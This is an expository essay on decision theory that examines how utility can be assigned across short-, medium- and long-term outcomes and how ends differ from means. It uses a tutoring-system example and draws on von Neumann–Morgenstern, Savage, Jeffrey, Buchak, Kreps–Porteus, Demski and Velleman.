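# Utility over short-term, medium-term and ultimate outcomes, and the difference between ends and means

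## Outcomes, utility functions and time horizons

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, so that the person or machine choosing prefers the option with the higher expected number. An outcome can be an event (such as passing an exam), a state of the world, or a whole history from start to finish. Introductory examples tend to have a single choice whose results all arrive together, as when a gambler draws a card and wins or loses. In ordinary choices, the results come in over months and years, and the early ones are parts or causes of the late ones. For example, people enrol on a course to get a qualification, which they want mostly for the work it leads to.

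That raises two questions. The first is whether one utility function can cover results at several horizons, a horizon being how far ahead someone counts consequences. Anyone who gives points for the qualification and more points for the job may be counting the same thing twice. The second is which of these results a person wants for their own sake, and which only for what they bring. People often confuse the two questions, but answering one doesn't answer the other. A careful planner could assign consistent numbers to the course, the qualification and the job without knowing which of them mattered in itself.

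### A tutoring system

Suppose a tutoring program decides each evening what a student will study. The people who run it want the student to finish today's lesson, pass an exam in June, and be competent in five years at a job that uses the subject. These outcomes are nested, meaning that they lie at different horizons and the earlier ones help bring about the later ones. The program can drill past exam papers or teach the underlying material. Drilling may well get the student through the lesson sooner and may help more with the exam, while teaching may help more with the job.

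Every link in the chain is uncertain. A student can finish every lesson and still fail the exam, pass the exam and soon forget the material, or fail the exam and become good at the job another way. A lesson may also be worth something regardless of its later results, if the student enjoys it.

People who evaluate public programmes have drawn chains of this kind since at least the 1990s, using a "logic model", a one-page diagram with a programme's activities on the left and its intended results on the right. In the University of Wisconsin Extension's *Chain of Outcomes*, a training page for evaluators, a school programme improves relations between school and home, which should raise attendance and, in turn, academic performance. Evaluators usually divide outcomes into short-, medium- and long-term, though there may be any number of steps between the first and the last. The CDC's *Step 2*,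 guidance from the American public-health agency, recommends building the chain either by starting with the activities and repeatedly asking "so what", or by starting with the desired result and asking "how to" reach it.

The National Comprehensive Center's *Evaluating the Impact of ARP/ESSER-Funded Programs Using Logic Models*, a handout for American education agencies, uses a tutoring programme as an example. Multilingual high-school students receive one-to-one science and mathematics tutoring three times a week for 36 weeks. The short-term outcomes (up to one year) include a better relationship between tutor and student. The medium-term outcomes (two to three years) are better engagement and attendance. After four years or more, the programme should have put more students on track to graduate.

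These diagrams show little besides causal claims. An arrow from attendance to graduation means that attendance should lead to graduation. It does not show how much attendance is worth, or whether a programme that raised attendance but not graduation would have achieved anything. Where to end the chain is also a choice. The University of Wisconsin Extension gives a second example, a food-safety course for elderly people, in which the chain ends with fewer food-borne illnesses. It notes that the chain could extend to reduced health costs and a higher quality of life. The people involved may disagree about where the chain should end. The Diversity Institute's *Universal Evaluation Toolkit for Academic Tutoring Programs* (2022) advises organisations to discuss and agree on the intended outcomes before measuring any, since staff, partners and funders may have different views of what the tutoring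 is for.

### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Decision theory offers a way to find the weights that the diagrams lack. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat that has a probability of one half of being seaworthy. Living on the boat has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home has utility 100 either way. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Living on the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying at home, so it is the better choice according to the theory.

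In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of where utility numbers come from. They began with preferences over lotteries. A preference can be thought of as a judgement that one option is more choiceworthy than another, and a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The term covers far more than gambling. When the tutoring system picks an exercise, for example, it in effect picks a lottery over outcomes for the student.

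Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). An agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers (independence). They proved that any agent who meets all four conditions has a utility function over outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

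The proof also shows how to assign utilities. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so the scale has no natural zero, and it makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another. But ratios between differences in utility are meaningful. For example, the step from failing to passing may be three times as large as the step from passing to passing well.

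The theorem takes the set of outcomes as given and does not specify how long an outcome lasts or when it arrives. An outcome may be a moment's pleasure or a whole career. The order of events doesn't matter either, because the theorem treats a gamble on a gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the probabilities multiplied through. An even chance of passing the exam followed by an even chance of a job is a one-in-four chance of both, whether the second result comes the next morning or in five years. Anyone who cares about the wait has to include it in the description of the outcomes.

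The outcomes in a lottery must be mutually exclusive, so nested outcomes such as "finishes the lesson", "passes the exam" and "is competent at the job" cannot be separate prizes in the same lottery, because one student can achieve all three. One remedy is to describe outcomes more fully. Thoma reports a rule from the philosopher James Joyce that a description needs more detail if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. By that test, "passes the exam" needs more detail, because the people who run the tutoring system would rather the student passed and became competent than passed and did not. Three yes-or-no results give eight full combinations, and the utility function would have to cover them all.

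Nobody deliberates with every relevant detail in view. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, called a decision problem that included every relevant eventuality a "grand world" problem. Real agents solve small-world problems, with coarser outcomes. Whether they can safely do so depends on the theory. In the version Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, the value of a coarse outcome is always a function of the values of the finer outcomes within it, and stays the same however the coarse outcome is divided. Thoma calls this partition invariance and notes that Savage's theory lacks it. Partition invariance allows a nested outcome such as "passes the exam" to have its own utility, provided that utility correctly reflects the various futures that passing might lead to.

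Expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but, as Thoma explains, does not prescribe what an agent's ends should be. Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. A high utility for passing the exam also doesn't show why the agent wants to pass. How far one can infer motives from utilities depends on what one takes utility to be. Realists think it measures something in the agent's psychology, such as strength of desire, while constructivists regard it as only a convenient summary of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cautions that the utility function over ultimate outcomes derived from Savage's theorem need not match the agent's actual desires, although such a match may still be the best explanation of why the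 preferences fit so well.

### States, rewards and value functions

Researchers who build artificial agents mostly use a different model, in which time is explicit. Murphy (2025) describes the usual form, the Markov decision process, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods by which a system learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to a given state depends only on the current state and the action, and "Markov" refers to this independence from earlier history. The assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because a modeller can always expand the state to include whatever part of the past still matters. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state.

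A version of the tutoring example needs three states: lesson finished, exam passed, and competent at the job. After the lesson, the system chooses between drilling and teaching, and the choice affects the probability p that the student passes the exam. A student who passes becomes competent at the job with probability q. If either step fails, the process stops and there is no more reward.

The agent's aim is a large total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, does the reducing: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. The return from a given moment is the sum of all rewards from then on, each multiplied by its share of the discount. Murphy points out that it obeys a simple recursion, in which today's return is today's reward plus γ times tomorrow's return. The value function V gives the expected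 return from each state under a given policy. Writing r for the reward in each state, the sketch becomes:

V(competent) = r(competent)
V(passed) = r(passed) + γ × q × V(competent)
V(lesson) = r(lesson) + γ × p × V(passed)

Suppose the designer rewards only competence. The lesson's value is then γ² × p × q × r(competent), which is above zero even though the lesson itself carries no reward.

The discount factor γ deserves some suspicion because it implicitly sets the agent's time horizon. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.99 suits an agent that expects to last about a hundred steps. In his example, a reward of 1 after 15 steps counts for 0.86. But if one step is one day, a reward five years away counts for about one hundred-millionth of its undiscounted value, and a tutoring system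 with that setting would give almost no weight to the student's career. When the process has a fixed and known length, the designer can avoid this problem by setting γ to 1.

Murphy correctly treats choosing the policy with the highest expected total reward as an instance of maximising expected utility. But von Neumann and Morgenstern left open what counts as an outcome and what form its utility takes. In this model, the outcome is the entire sequence of states and actions, and its utility is a discounted sum of the rewards at each step.

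### Terminal and instrumental value

A thing has terminal value if it is worth having for its own sake. It has instrumental value if it is worth having for what someone expects it to lead to. Many things have both. For example, a student can be glad on the day to have passed an exam and also need the pass for a job application. These are working definitions, since philosophers disagree about how to draw the line.

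Careless use of the term "utility function" tends to blur ends and means. *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions*, a forum post from QURI, a group that wants to write people's utility functions as computer code, separates a terminal utility function from a "proximal" one. The sample terminal function is very short, with 5 points for a unit of one's own happiness, 3 for a unit of a relative's and 1 for a unit of interestingness in the universe. The proximal function lists particular events and could be extended indefinitely: 5 for gaining a dollar, −30 for an average headache, 10 for seeing a family member smile. Its numbers are estimates of how far each event serves the terminal values. One commenter objected that a function over anything less than complete histories of the world should perhaps be called a value function, but couldn't find a source for that convention.

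The Markov decision process offers a clean way to separate ends from means. The reward at each step represents what the agent's designer wants for its own sake. The value function represents a state's total worth, which is the reward plus the discounted expected value of what comes next. Subtracting the reward from the value leaves the state's instrumental value. In the sketch that rewards only competence, all the value of passing the exam is instrumental.

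The mathematics does not require this reading. A designer who cares about finished lessons only as a means may still reward them to help the system learn, and then the reward does not mark an end. A state's instrumental value also depends on the policy followed from it. For example, a pass in June has little instrumental value for a student who will never apply for the job.

### Three treatments of nested outcomes

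A designer can bring lesson, exam and job under a single utility function by deriving the earlier values from the later ones. The designer assigns a utility to competence in five years and values the exam at the expected utility that follows from passing it. This avoids counting the same benefit twice, but it requires probabilities for every later step and gives no value to enjoying the lesson.

Another option is to treat whole histories as the outcomes. The utility function then assigns a number to each sequence of events, such as finishing the lessons, failing the exam and becoming competent anyway. This number can reflect things that the final state leaves out, such as whether the student cheated or spent the years in misery. But the list of histories can be enormous. A year of daily lessons, each either finished or not, already yields 2³⁶⁵ histories, a number with 110 digits.

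The designer can instead score the evening, the summer and the working years separately and add the scores, with or without a discount, as in a Markov decision process. This is much simpler, and it counts the enjoyment of the lesson. It works only if each period can be scored independently of the others, and if the score for passing the exam excludes the value of the career, which later periods will count.

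## Deriving the value of an intermediate outcome from what follows it

A designer who derives the value of an exam pass from the value of a later career has to stop tracing consequences at some point, because competence at a job is itself worth having partly for what follows, such as a salary or the chance of a better job. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), Savage let the decision-maker stop early by treating an uncertain prospect as though it were a sure result, and he worked out when this is safe.

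### Small worlds

Savage contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with the advice to cross bridges when you come to them. Taken to its limit, the first would require a person to choose a single policy for the rest of their life, covering every eventuality in detail. He thought this ridiculous because it is far beyond human ability, and said that nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. In his view, people who follow the second proverb are isolating a problem small enough that they can apply the first to it.

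Savage gives the example of a man called Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three definite enjoyments. But the convertible is more fragile, and that will be worth it only if Jones arranges a long holiday somewhere warm. If someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the money, and if prices rise sharply, he will be glad he bought a car. A consequence that seems sure is therefore a gamble when described in more detail. Savage suspected that no real consequence is free of such uncertainty.

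Savage treated each state of a small world, such as a particular lottery ticket winning, as a group of states in the fully detailed grand world. A prize in the small world, such as the convertible, is an act in the grand world, because its worth still depends on which detailed state is the true one. The prize's utility is the expected value of that act in the grand world. Some prizes, such as cash, mainly give their owner further choices, and he suggested representing them by the best act they make available. An exam pass would then be valued by the best use the student could make of it, which overstates its value if the student will never apply for a job.

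This procedure assumes that the agent can put a value on the prize. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, discusses agents who cannot assign a unique consequence to every state. She calls this option uncertainty and argues that it is incompatible with Savage's small worlds.

Savage then asked when the small world yields the same probabilities and utilities as the grand one. It isn't enough for the agent's small-world preferences to satisfy his postulates of rational choice. For any two prizes f and f′, and any small-world event B with a probability above zero, they must also satisfy

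E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

where E stands for expected value in the grand world. In words, the average advantage of one prize over another must be the same whichever small-world event occurs. Ordinary lotteries meet this condition, since a car is worth no more to the winner if the ticket was number 17 than if it was number 52.

Savage gives a mathematical example of failure. The grand world is a square with probability spread evenly over it, and the small-world states are the vertical lines that make up the square. The available prizes are nothing and various multiples of one prize, whose worth varies across the square.

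An umbrella is a simpler example. Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that an umbrella is worth 3 in the rain and 1 in dry weather, or 2 on average. The promise of an umbrella if it rains is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the promise of one if it stays dry is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An observer who assumed that the umbrella had a fixed value would conclude from a person's bets that they considered rain three times as likely as dry weather, a probability of 0.75. Savage derived the general formula, in which the apparent probability of B is its true probability multiplied by E(f − f′ | B) / E(f − f′). For rain, this gives 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75.

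The person's choices don't reveal the mistake. A fixed utility of 2 multiplied by the false probability of 0.75 gives 1.5, which is correct. Savage proved, somewhat to his surprise, that this happens in general. If the small-world preferences satisfy his postulates, the expected values of the prizes always work as utilities when paired with the distorted probabilities. The error appears when someone multiplies the fixed utility by the true probability, as a designer who estimates the two separately would, and gets 1 instead of 1.5.

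Savage admitted he had no practical test for his condition, because checking it requires the detailed knowledge that the small world was supposed to make unnecessary. He thought people were unlikely to be misled but still advised caution. His confidence seems reasonable for lotteries, but less reasonable for prizes that are steps towards something else.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes the stricter view that Savage meant his whole theory only for small worlds. According to Binmore, Savage expected people to compare their snap judgements and revise them until they were consistent, which they can do only if they can examine in advance every piece of information they might later receive. In a large world, an event they had barely considered, such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008, may give them good reason to rethink their probabilities rather than merely update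 them. Binmore quotes Savage's words "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" in support, although Savage was describing the attempt to plan a whole life in detail. Binmore's argument does not depend on the quotation, and it applies to long chains of outcomes. Over five years, a student will meet events that no designer listed, and a value derived for passing the exam will not account for them.

### Jeffrey's averaging rule

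Savage kept acts, states and consequences separate. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, all three are propositions. "The system drills past papers", "the student passes" and "the student becomes competent" each have a probability and a desirability, which is Jeffrey's term for utility. To find the desirability of a proposition A, one divides it into mutually exclusive ways it could be true, A₁ to Aₙ, and takes their average, weighted by probability:

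des(A) = P(A₁ | A) × des(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ | A) × des(Aₙ)

For instance, "the student passes" divides into "the student passes and becomes competent" and "the student passes and does not". Partition invariance guarantees that dividing each of these again, by salary or by city, gives the same answer.

The desirability of passing already includes the value of the career that may follow, so adding that value separately would count it twice. Desirability is an average over the ways passing could turn out, so it can't be higher than the best of them or lower than the worst.

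### Drilling, teaching and the value of a pass

Suppose competence at the job is worth 10, incompetence is worth 0, and nothing else counts. The tutoring system can either teach the material carefully or drill past papers, with the following chances.

| Method | Chance of passing | Chance of competence after a pass | Chance of competence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
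| Drilling | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

After careful teaching, a pass is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and a fail is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so careful teaching is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. After drilling, a pass is worth 4 and a fail is worth 2, so drilling is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. Careful teaching is better, even though nearly half of the drilled students who pass would have failed under it.

Now suppose the designer calculated the values of passing and failing using students who had been taught carefully, and stored them as fixed scores of 8 and 3. Drilling would then appear to be worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5. The system would switch to drilling, and the student's chance of becoming competent would fall from 55% to 38%.

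Averaging over both methods does not solve the problem. If half the students receive each method, a pass is worth about 5.4 overall and a fail about 2.8. With those values, drilling scores 5.2 and teaching 4.1, so the system still wrongly chooses drilling. The values for a pass and a fail are correct desirabilities in Jeffrey's sense for someone who knows whether a student passed but not how the student was taught. But they cannot be used to choose between the methods, because the choice of method changes what a pass is worth.

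A single score for passing works only if, once the exam result is known, the method makes no further difference to the probability of competence. Here, a pass leads to competence with probability 0.8 after teaching but only 0.4 after drilling. With several ultimate outcomes of different values, different probabilities could happen to average out to the same score, but a designer can't count on that. Statisticians need a similar condition when they use a short-term measure in place of a long-term outcome.

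A wrong score does not always lead to a wrong choice. With scores of 8 and 3, the system would still choose teaching if drilling gave the student less than a 50% chance of passing. The fixed scores led to the wrong choice here because drilling was much better at producing the outcome that was scored too high.

One remedy is to give "passed after teaching" and "passed after drilling" separate values, 8 and 4. In a Markov decision process, the designer would do this by adding the method to the state. The earlier sketch of the tutoring system used a single probability q that a student who passed would become competent, which amounts to assuming that the method makes no difference to that probability once the student has passed.

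Another remedy is to find a better intermediate outcome. Suppose the difference arises because some students understand the material and others don't. Those who understand it become competent with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, regardless of method or exam result. The figures in the table would follow if teaching led to understanding in 56.25% of cases and drilling in 35%, with suitable shares of students who understand the material among those who pass and those who fail. Understanding is then worth 9 and its absence 1, whichever method the system uses. Teaching scores 0.5625 × 9 + 0.4375 × 1 = 5.5 and drilling scores 0.35 × 9 + 0.65 × 1 = 3.8, as before. Understanding is harder to observe than an exam result, which is presumably why the designer wanted to score the exam.

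Savage discussed a similar case, in which a person preparing for a picnic has enough money for a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. They prefer the bathing suit but would change their mind on learning that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage concluded that the proper consequences were experiences, such as a swim with friends or sitting on the beach with a new racket while everyone else swam, rather than owning the suit. One of his postulates requires that new information about the world never reverse a preference between consequences. In the exam example, meeting this requirement isn't enough to give each result a fixed score. A pass is better than a fail under both methods, so the preference isn't reversed, but it is better by 5 points after teaching and by only 2 after drilling.

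One objection to Jeffrey's rule itself is that the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be, which may differ from what making it true would achieve. Able students may be more likely both to pass the exam and to do well at work, in which case part of the 5-point gap between a pass and a fail reflects the student's ability rather than the certificate. A system that could alter the exam record might then expect to gain 5 points by turning a fail into a pass, when it would gain little or nothing. Jeffrey's defenders can reply that "passes because the system altered the record" is a different proposition from "passes", with a lower desirability. Causal decision theorists prefer to replace the probability of competence given a pass with the probability that a pass would cause competence. Some also object that Jeffrey's agents must assign probabilities to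 their own choices. For example, the value of 5.4 for a pass depended on how often the system would drill.

### Attitudes to risk

Averaging ignores how widely the possible results are spread. Many people care about the spread, as the economist Maurice Allais showed with a pair of choices in the 1950s. In the first, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. In the second, they choose between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, and most take the chance of $5 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes both choices maximize expected utility.

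The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits them. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst result and adds each possible improvement in turn, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements get less weight than their probability, so the agent is cautious. With this function, and with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the certain million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.9901. In the second pair, the chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the chance of $1 million scores 0.0121. Both rankings match what most people choose.

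The drawback is that the value of a gamble now depends on how finely one describes it. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) illustrate this in *Risk writ large* with a gamble whose utility is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 5/9. But if one first combines the two lower results into a single outcome, with a risk-weighted value of 1/4, the whole gamble is worth only 4/9.

The same thing happens in the tutoring example. Careful teaching gives a 0.55 chance of competence overall, so its risk-weighted value is 0.55² × 10, or about 3.0. If the designer instead values the exam results first, a pass is worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 and a fail 0.3² × 10 = 0.9. Teaching is then worth 0.9 + 0.5² × 5.5, or about 2.3. An alternative with a guaranteed value of 2.5 would be worse than teaching on the first calculation and better on the second. So it isn't safe for an agent of this kind to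 derive a value for the pass and then use it without regard to how it was derived.

Buchak answers that the theory applies only to final outcomes, whose value does not depend on anything further about the world. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines its treatment of Allais's choices, because a million dollars is not a final outcome. The winner may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. They therefore replace each sum of money with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the utility of that sum and with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², the gamble in the first pair then scores 0.900 and the "certain" million 0.887. In the second pair, the chance of $5 million remains the better option. The theory therefore gives the same choices as expected utility theory and no longer produces the caution it was meant to explain.

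A standard deviation of 0.2 is already small. It implies that people are more than 99.9999% sure that life without the million will turn out worse than they would normally expect life with it to be. When Thoma and Weisberg reduced it to 0.1, they could recover the usual choices by raising p to a power between 2.05 and almost 2.9. At 0.19, the power had to be between 2.5 and 2.6, and at 0.2 they found none that worked. Even r(p) = p² represents extreme caution. Someone with that function who values every dollar equally would turn down an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100.

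Thoma and Weisberg considered two defences. The first, which they find in the work of the philosopher Edward McClennen, is that agents may decide for themselves where to stop describing the future. But someone who ignores interest rates when choosing between Allais's gambles will care about them when opening a savings account, so the theory's advice would depend on the setting. The second is that money protects people against later misfortune and so narrows the bell curve. Allowing for this helped only when the risk function's power was between about 2.1 and 2.7, and only with very particular curves. They acknowledged that other risk functions, or more realistic pictures of how lives turn out, might do better.

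Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) responds to Thoma and Weisberg's criticism in the same journal, and Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026) extends her approach. The tutoring calculation needs no assumptions about bell curves, so it stands whether or not her approach can explain Allais's choices. Buchak herself points out that, given some plausible assumptions, her theory and expected utility theory recommend much the same choices once the outcomes are described in full. Thoma and Weisberg conclude that people who can't describe the outcomes in full would do better to use expected utility theory on a simplified problem, since simplifying does not change its answer.

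### When the uncertainty ends

Averaging also leaves out when people learn the outcome. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether a student becomes competent, and the student could learn the result now or in five years. If early news would let the student change course, it has value under expected utility theory because it leads to better decisions. Otherwise, early and late news are equally good under the theory.

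In 1978, the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a theory in which when an agent learns an outcome can matter, even if nobody can act on the news. The agent still works backwards from the last period. At each stage, it averages the values that might follow, then applies a function to the average. If the function is a straight line, the result is ordinary expected utility. If it curves upwards, the agent prefers to know early, and if it curves downwards, to know late.

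Suppose a function squares a value and divides the square by 10. A student who will learn the result late has an average value of 5, which the function turns into 2.5. A student who learns it now has a value of either 10 or 0, which the function leaves unchanged, so the average remains 5. Learning the result early is therefore better by 2.5 points, although the chance of competence is the same.

This departs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's treatment of a gamble on a gamble, in which only the overall probabilities count, but it still derives earlier values from later ones step by step. Kreps and Porteus also assumed dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's choice agree with the preferences it will have tomorrow. A designer could therefore still value a pass by looking ahead, but would need to know both the odds and when the remaining uncertainty would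 end.

Critics can object that no new theory is needed, because ordinary expected utility theory can explain the preference once the outcome is described more fully. If five years of waiting would make the student anxious, the anxiety is part of the outcome. That is the right treatment for anxiety, but it is less convincing for someone who would be no calmer for knowing early and simply prefers to know. One could also add "found out early" to the description of that person's outcome. However, if any preference can be accommodated by adding a detail, expected utility theory rules out very little.

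### Doing without a last outcome

Jeffrey's averaging rule needs neither the final outcomes that Buchak's theory requires nor the last period that a backward calculation starts from. In the version he developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, every proposition can be divided into finer ones without end, so there is no smallest outcome that describes the world completely. A pass can still have a desirability of 8, as long as this equals the average for the ways of passing, which in turn equal the averages for their own subdivisions, and so on. The rule only requires the numbers at different levels to be consistent with each other, so it can assign values without reaching a final outcome. If whole histories are the outcomes, by contrast, every value ultimately comes from complete descriptions.

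In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, an agent has beliefs about complete physical configurations of the universe, its utility function assigns a number to each configuration, and a computer program could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. Someone who cared about beauty would then need a utility function that could detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. Demski proposes starting from what the agent can think about. The agent can then have beliefs and desires about tables and chairs just as it can about quarks, and it needs expectations about particular events rather than a function over entire worlds.

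He illustrates the difference with a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whenever that happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can calculate the utility of every complete history. If it reads through the days looking for a press, and there is none, it will go on reading forever. But an agent can easily have an expectation about the button and revise it each day. Suppose it begins with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press it falls to about −3.3, and after two days to −6. The agent never has to evaluate an infinite history. (An agent with these preferences would press the button immediately, so the probabilities serve only to show that the expectations can be calculated.)

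A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, agreed that an agent should not need to know fundamental physics to have preferences, but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker theory only hinted at a solution. A full one would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it revises their desirability after an observation. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute, and pointed out that expected values can be just as intractable. Suppose a computer program chosen at random determines when the agent presses the button, with a press on day n if the program halts after n steps. Simulating the first thousand days is easy, but the probability that the agent will ever press the button is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

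Demski himself pointed out a further difficulty. He would like to replace the Jeffrey–Bolker conditions with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. If delay brought some benefit, an agent using this method could put off pressing the button forever while still believing it would eventually press it, and its expectations would remain coherent. In a later comment, he conceded that he had bundled separate claims together and set up a false dichotomy for illustration. One can define utility on events without caring whether it is computable. He also credited much of the essay's argument to Jeffrey.

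The objections do not refute the narrower claim that preferences can be coherent without a last outcome. But the numerical values must come from somewhere other than the averaging rule. The designer of the tutoring system could have followed the rule equally well while giving competence a value of 0 and its absence a value of 10, in which case drilling would have been the better method.

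## Taking whole histories as the outcomes

A designer who doesn't trust the scores derived for intermediate results can assign utilities to complete histories instead. In one history, the system teaches the material, and the student fails the exam but becomes competent anyway. In another, the system drills the student on past papers, and the student passes but never becomes competent. Each history is a single outcome that includes the short-term, medium-term and ultimate results. Only one history will occur, so the outcomes are mutually exclusive, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. The designer also can't count the exam twice, because it no longer has a separate score.

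Two methods, two exam results and two career results make eight histories. If the designer assigns a utility of 10 to the four that end in competence and 0 to the rest, the expected utility is again 5.5 for teaching and 3.8 for drilling. This time the designer doesn't have to ask whether the method still matters once the exam result is known, because each history includes the method.

### The number of histories

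Suppose there are three stages (an evening, a summer and a working life) and ten possible situations at each. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 histories to rank. If the designer could value each stage separately, 30 numbers would be enough. Adding a fourth stage would raise the number of histories to 10,000, but the number of separate values only to 40.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of assigning utilities requires someone to pick the best and worst histories, then compare each of the other 998 with a gamble between those two. At a minute per comparison, this takes more than 16 hours. The designer also needs to know how probable each history is under every policy the system might follow.

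A short rule can sometimes assign utilities to all the possible histories, so that they don't have to be listed one by one. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), an essay on the behaviour of advanced AI, gives the example of a writer who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. If each year either has a reader or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ histories, but the utility function takes one sentence to state: it is 1 if every year has a reader, and 0 otherwise. A full list is needed only when the utilities follow no such pattern.

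The writer's aim also shows why someone might accept the drawback. No single moment contains enough information to tell whether the writer has succeeded, because by the last year there may be no reliable record of who read the book in earlier years.

### Organic unities and the shape of a life

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. In his view, a beautiful object that nobody perceives has little value, and so does bare consciousness, but consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. He also thought that a crime followed by punishment could be less bad than the crime alone, even though the pain of punishment is itself bad.

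On Moore's account, each part keeps the value it would have if it existed by itself. The value of the whole is the sum of these values plus a further value, positive or negative, for their combination. For example, suppose a hard year of study is worth −4 and a pass is worth 6. If the study led to the pass, the combination might add 3, for a total of 5. If the student passed only because the examiners lost the papers and passed everyone, the combination would add nothing, and the total would be 2.

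Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, makes a similar case about lives by comparing two of them. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and improves through middle age to a peaceful retirement. The other begins happily, with early triumphs, and declines through a series of disasters to a miserable old age. He stipulates that every moment in one life corresponds to an equally good moment in the other. He thinks most people would still consider the improving life better for the person living it.

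Velleman argues only that their judgement is reasonable, not that it is right, whereas a theory that simply adds up moments rules it out from the start. He claims more generally that a person's well-being from moment to moment does not determine how good their life is for them. The two may match, but ordinarily only by accident. He allows an exception for someone kept semi-conscious and inactive from birth to death, because such a life would have almost no story.

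One could still treat a life's value as a sum by giving some periods more weight. The philosopher Michael Slote had suggested that goods matter more when they come late. Velleman replies by imagining a politician who knows nothing about his own life and must choose between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties. Velleman expects him to be indifferent, and to form a strong preference only when he learns that the later success would follow a long climb and the earlier one would precede a collapse.

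Velleman then argues that the value of a life depends on more than the full curve of the person's well-being. Suppose the politician's years of toil end either in an election victory or in a lottery win that lets him retire. He could be equally happy from then on in both cases, but the victory rewards his efforts, while the lottery win makes them superfluous. Velleman concludes that no formula can calculate the value of a life from the amounts and order of momentary well-being alone. Nor can one divide up the value of a life to find how well the person was doing at each moment.

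He explains this by comparing momentary well-being with financial well-being. Money may do people more good when they are healthy, so adding separate scores for wealth and health leaves out the interaction between them. Similarly, judging how someone is doing on Tuesday leaves out how Tuesday's events interact with Friday's.

Velleman also says that adding the value of a means to the value of its end would be double counting, since people would then have reason to pursue their ends by the most roundabout route available. Yet people think it important to learn something from a misfortune, even if they could get an equally valuable lesson from an encyclopedia. He thinks this is because the lesson changes the misfortune's place in the person's life. A utility function over histories can reflect this by giving a higher number to the history in which the misfortune taught the lesson, without scoring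 the misfortune separately as a means.

Part of Velleman's view is harder to fit into a single utility function. He holds that people have genuine interests both in each moment and in their life as a whole, and that neither kind overrides the other. He also thinks that some turns of events may be so bad that no number of happy moments elsewhere could make up for them. A utility function can represent this if additional happy moments count for less and less and their total never exceeds the loss. But the designer must still decide how much momentary happiness to give up for a better life story, and Velleman's argument doesn't determine that amount.

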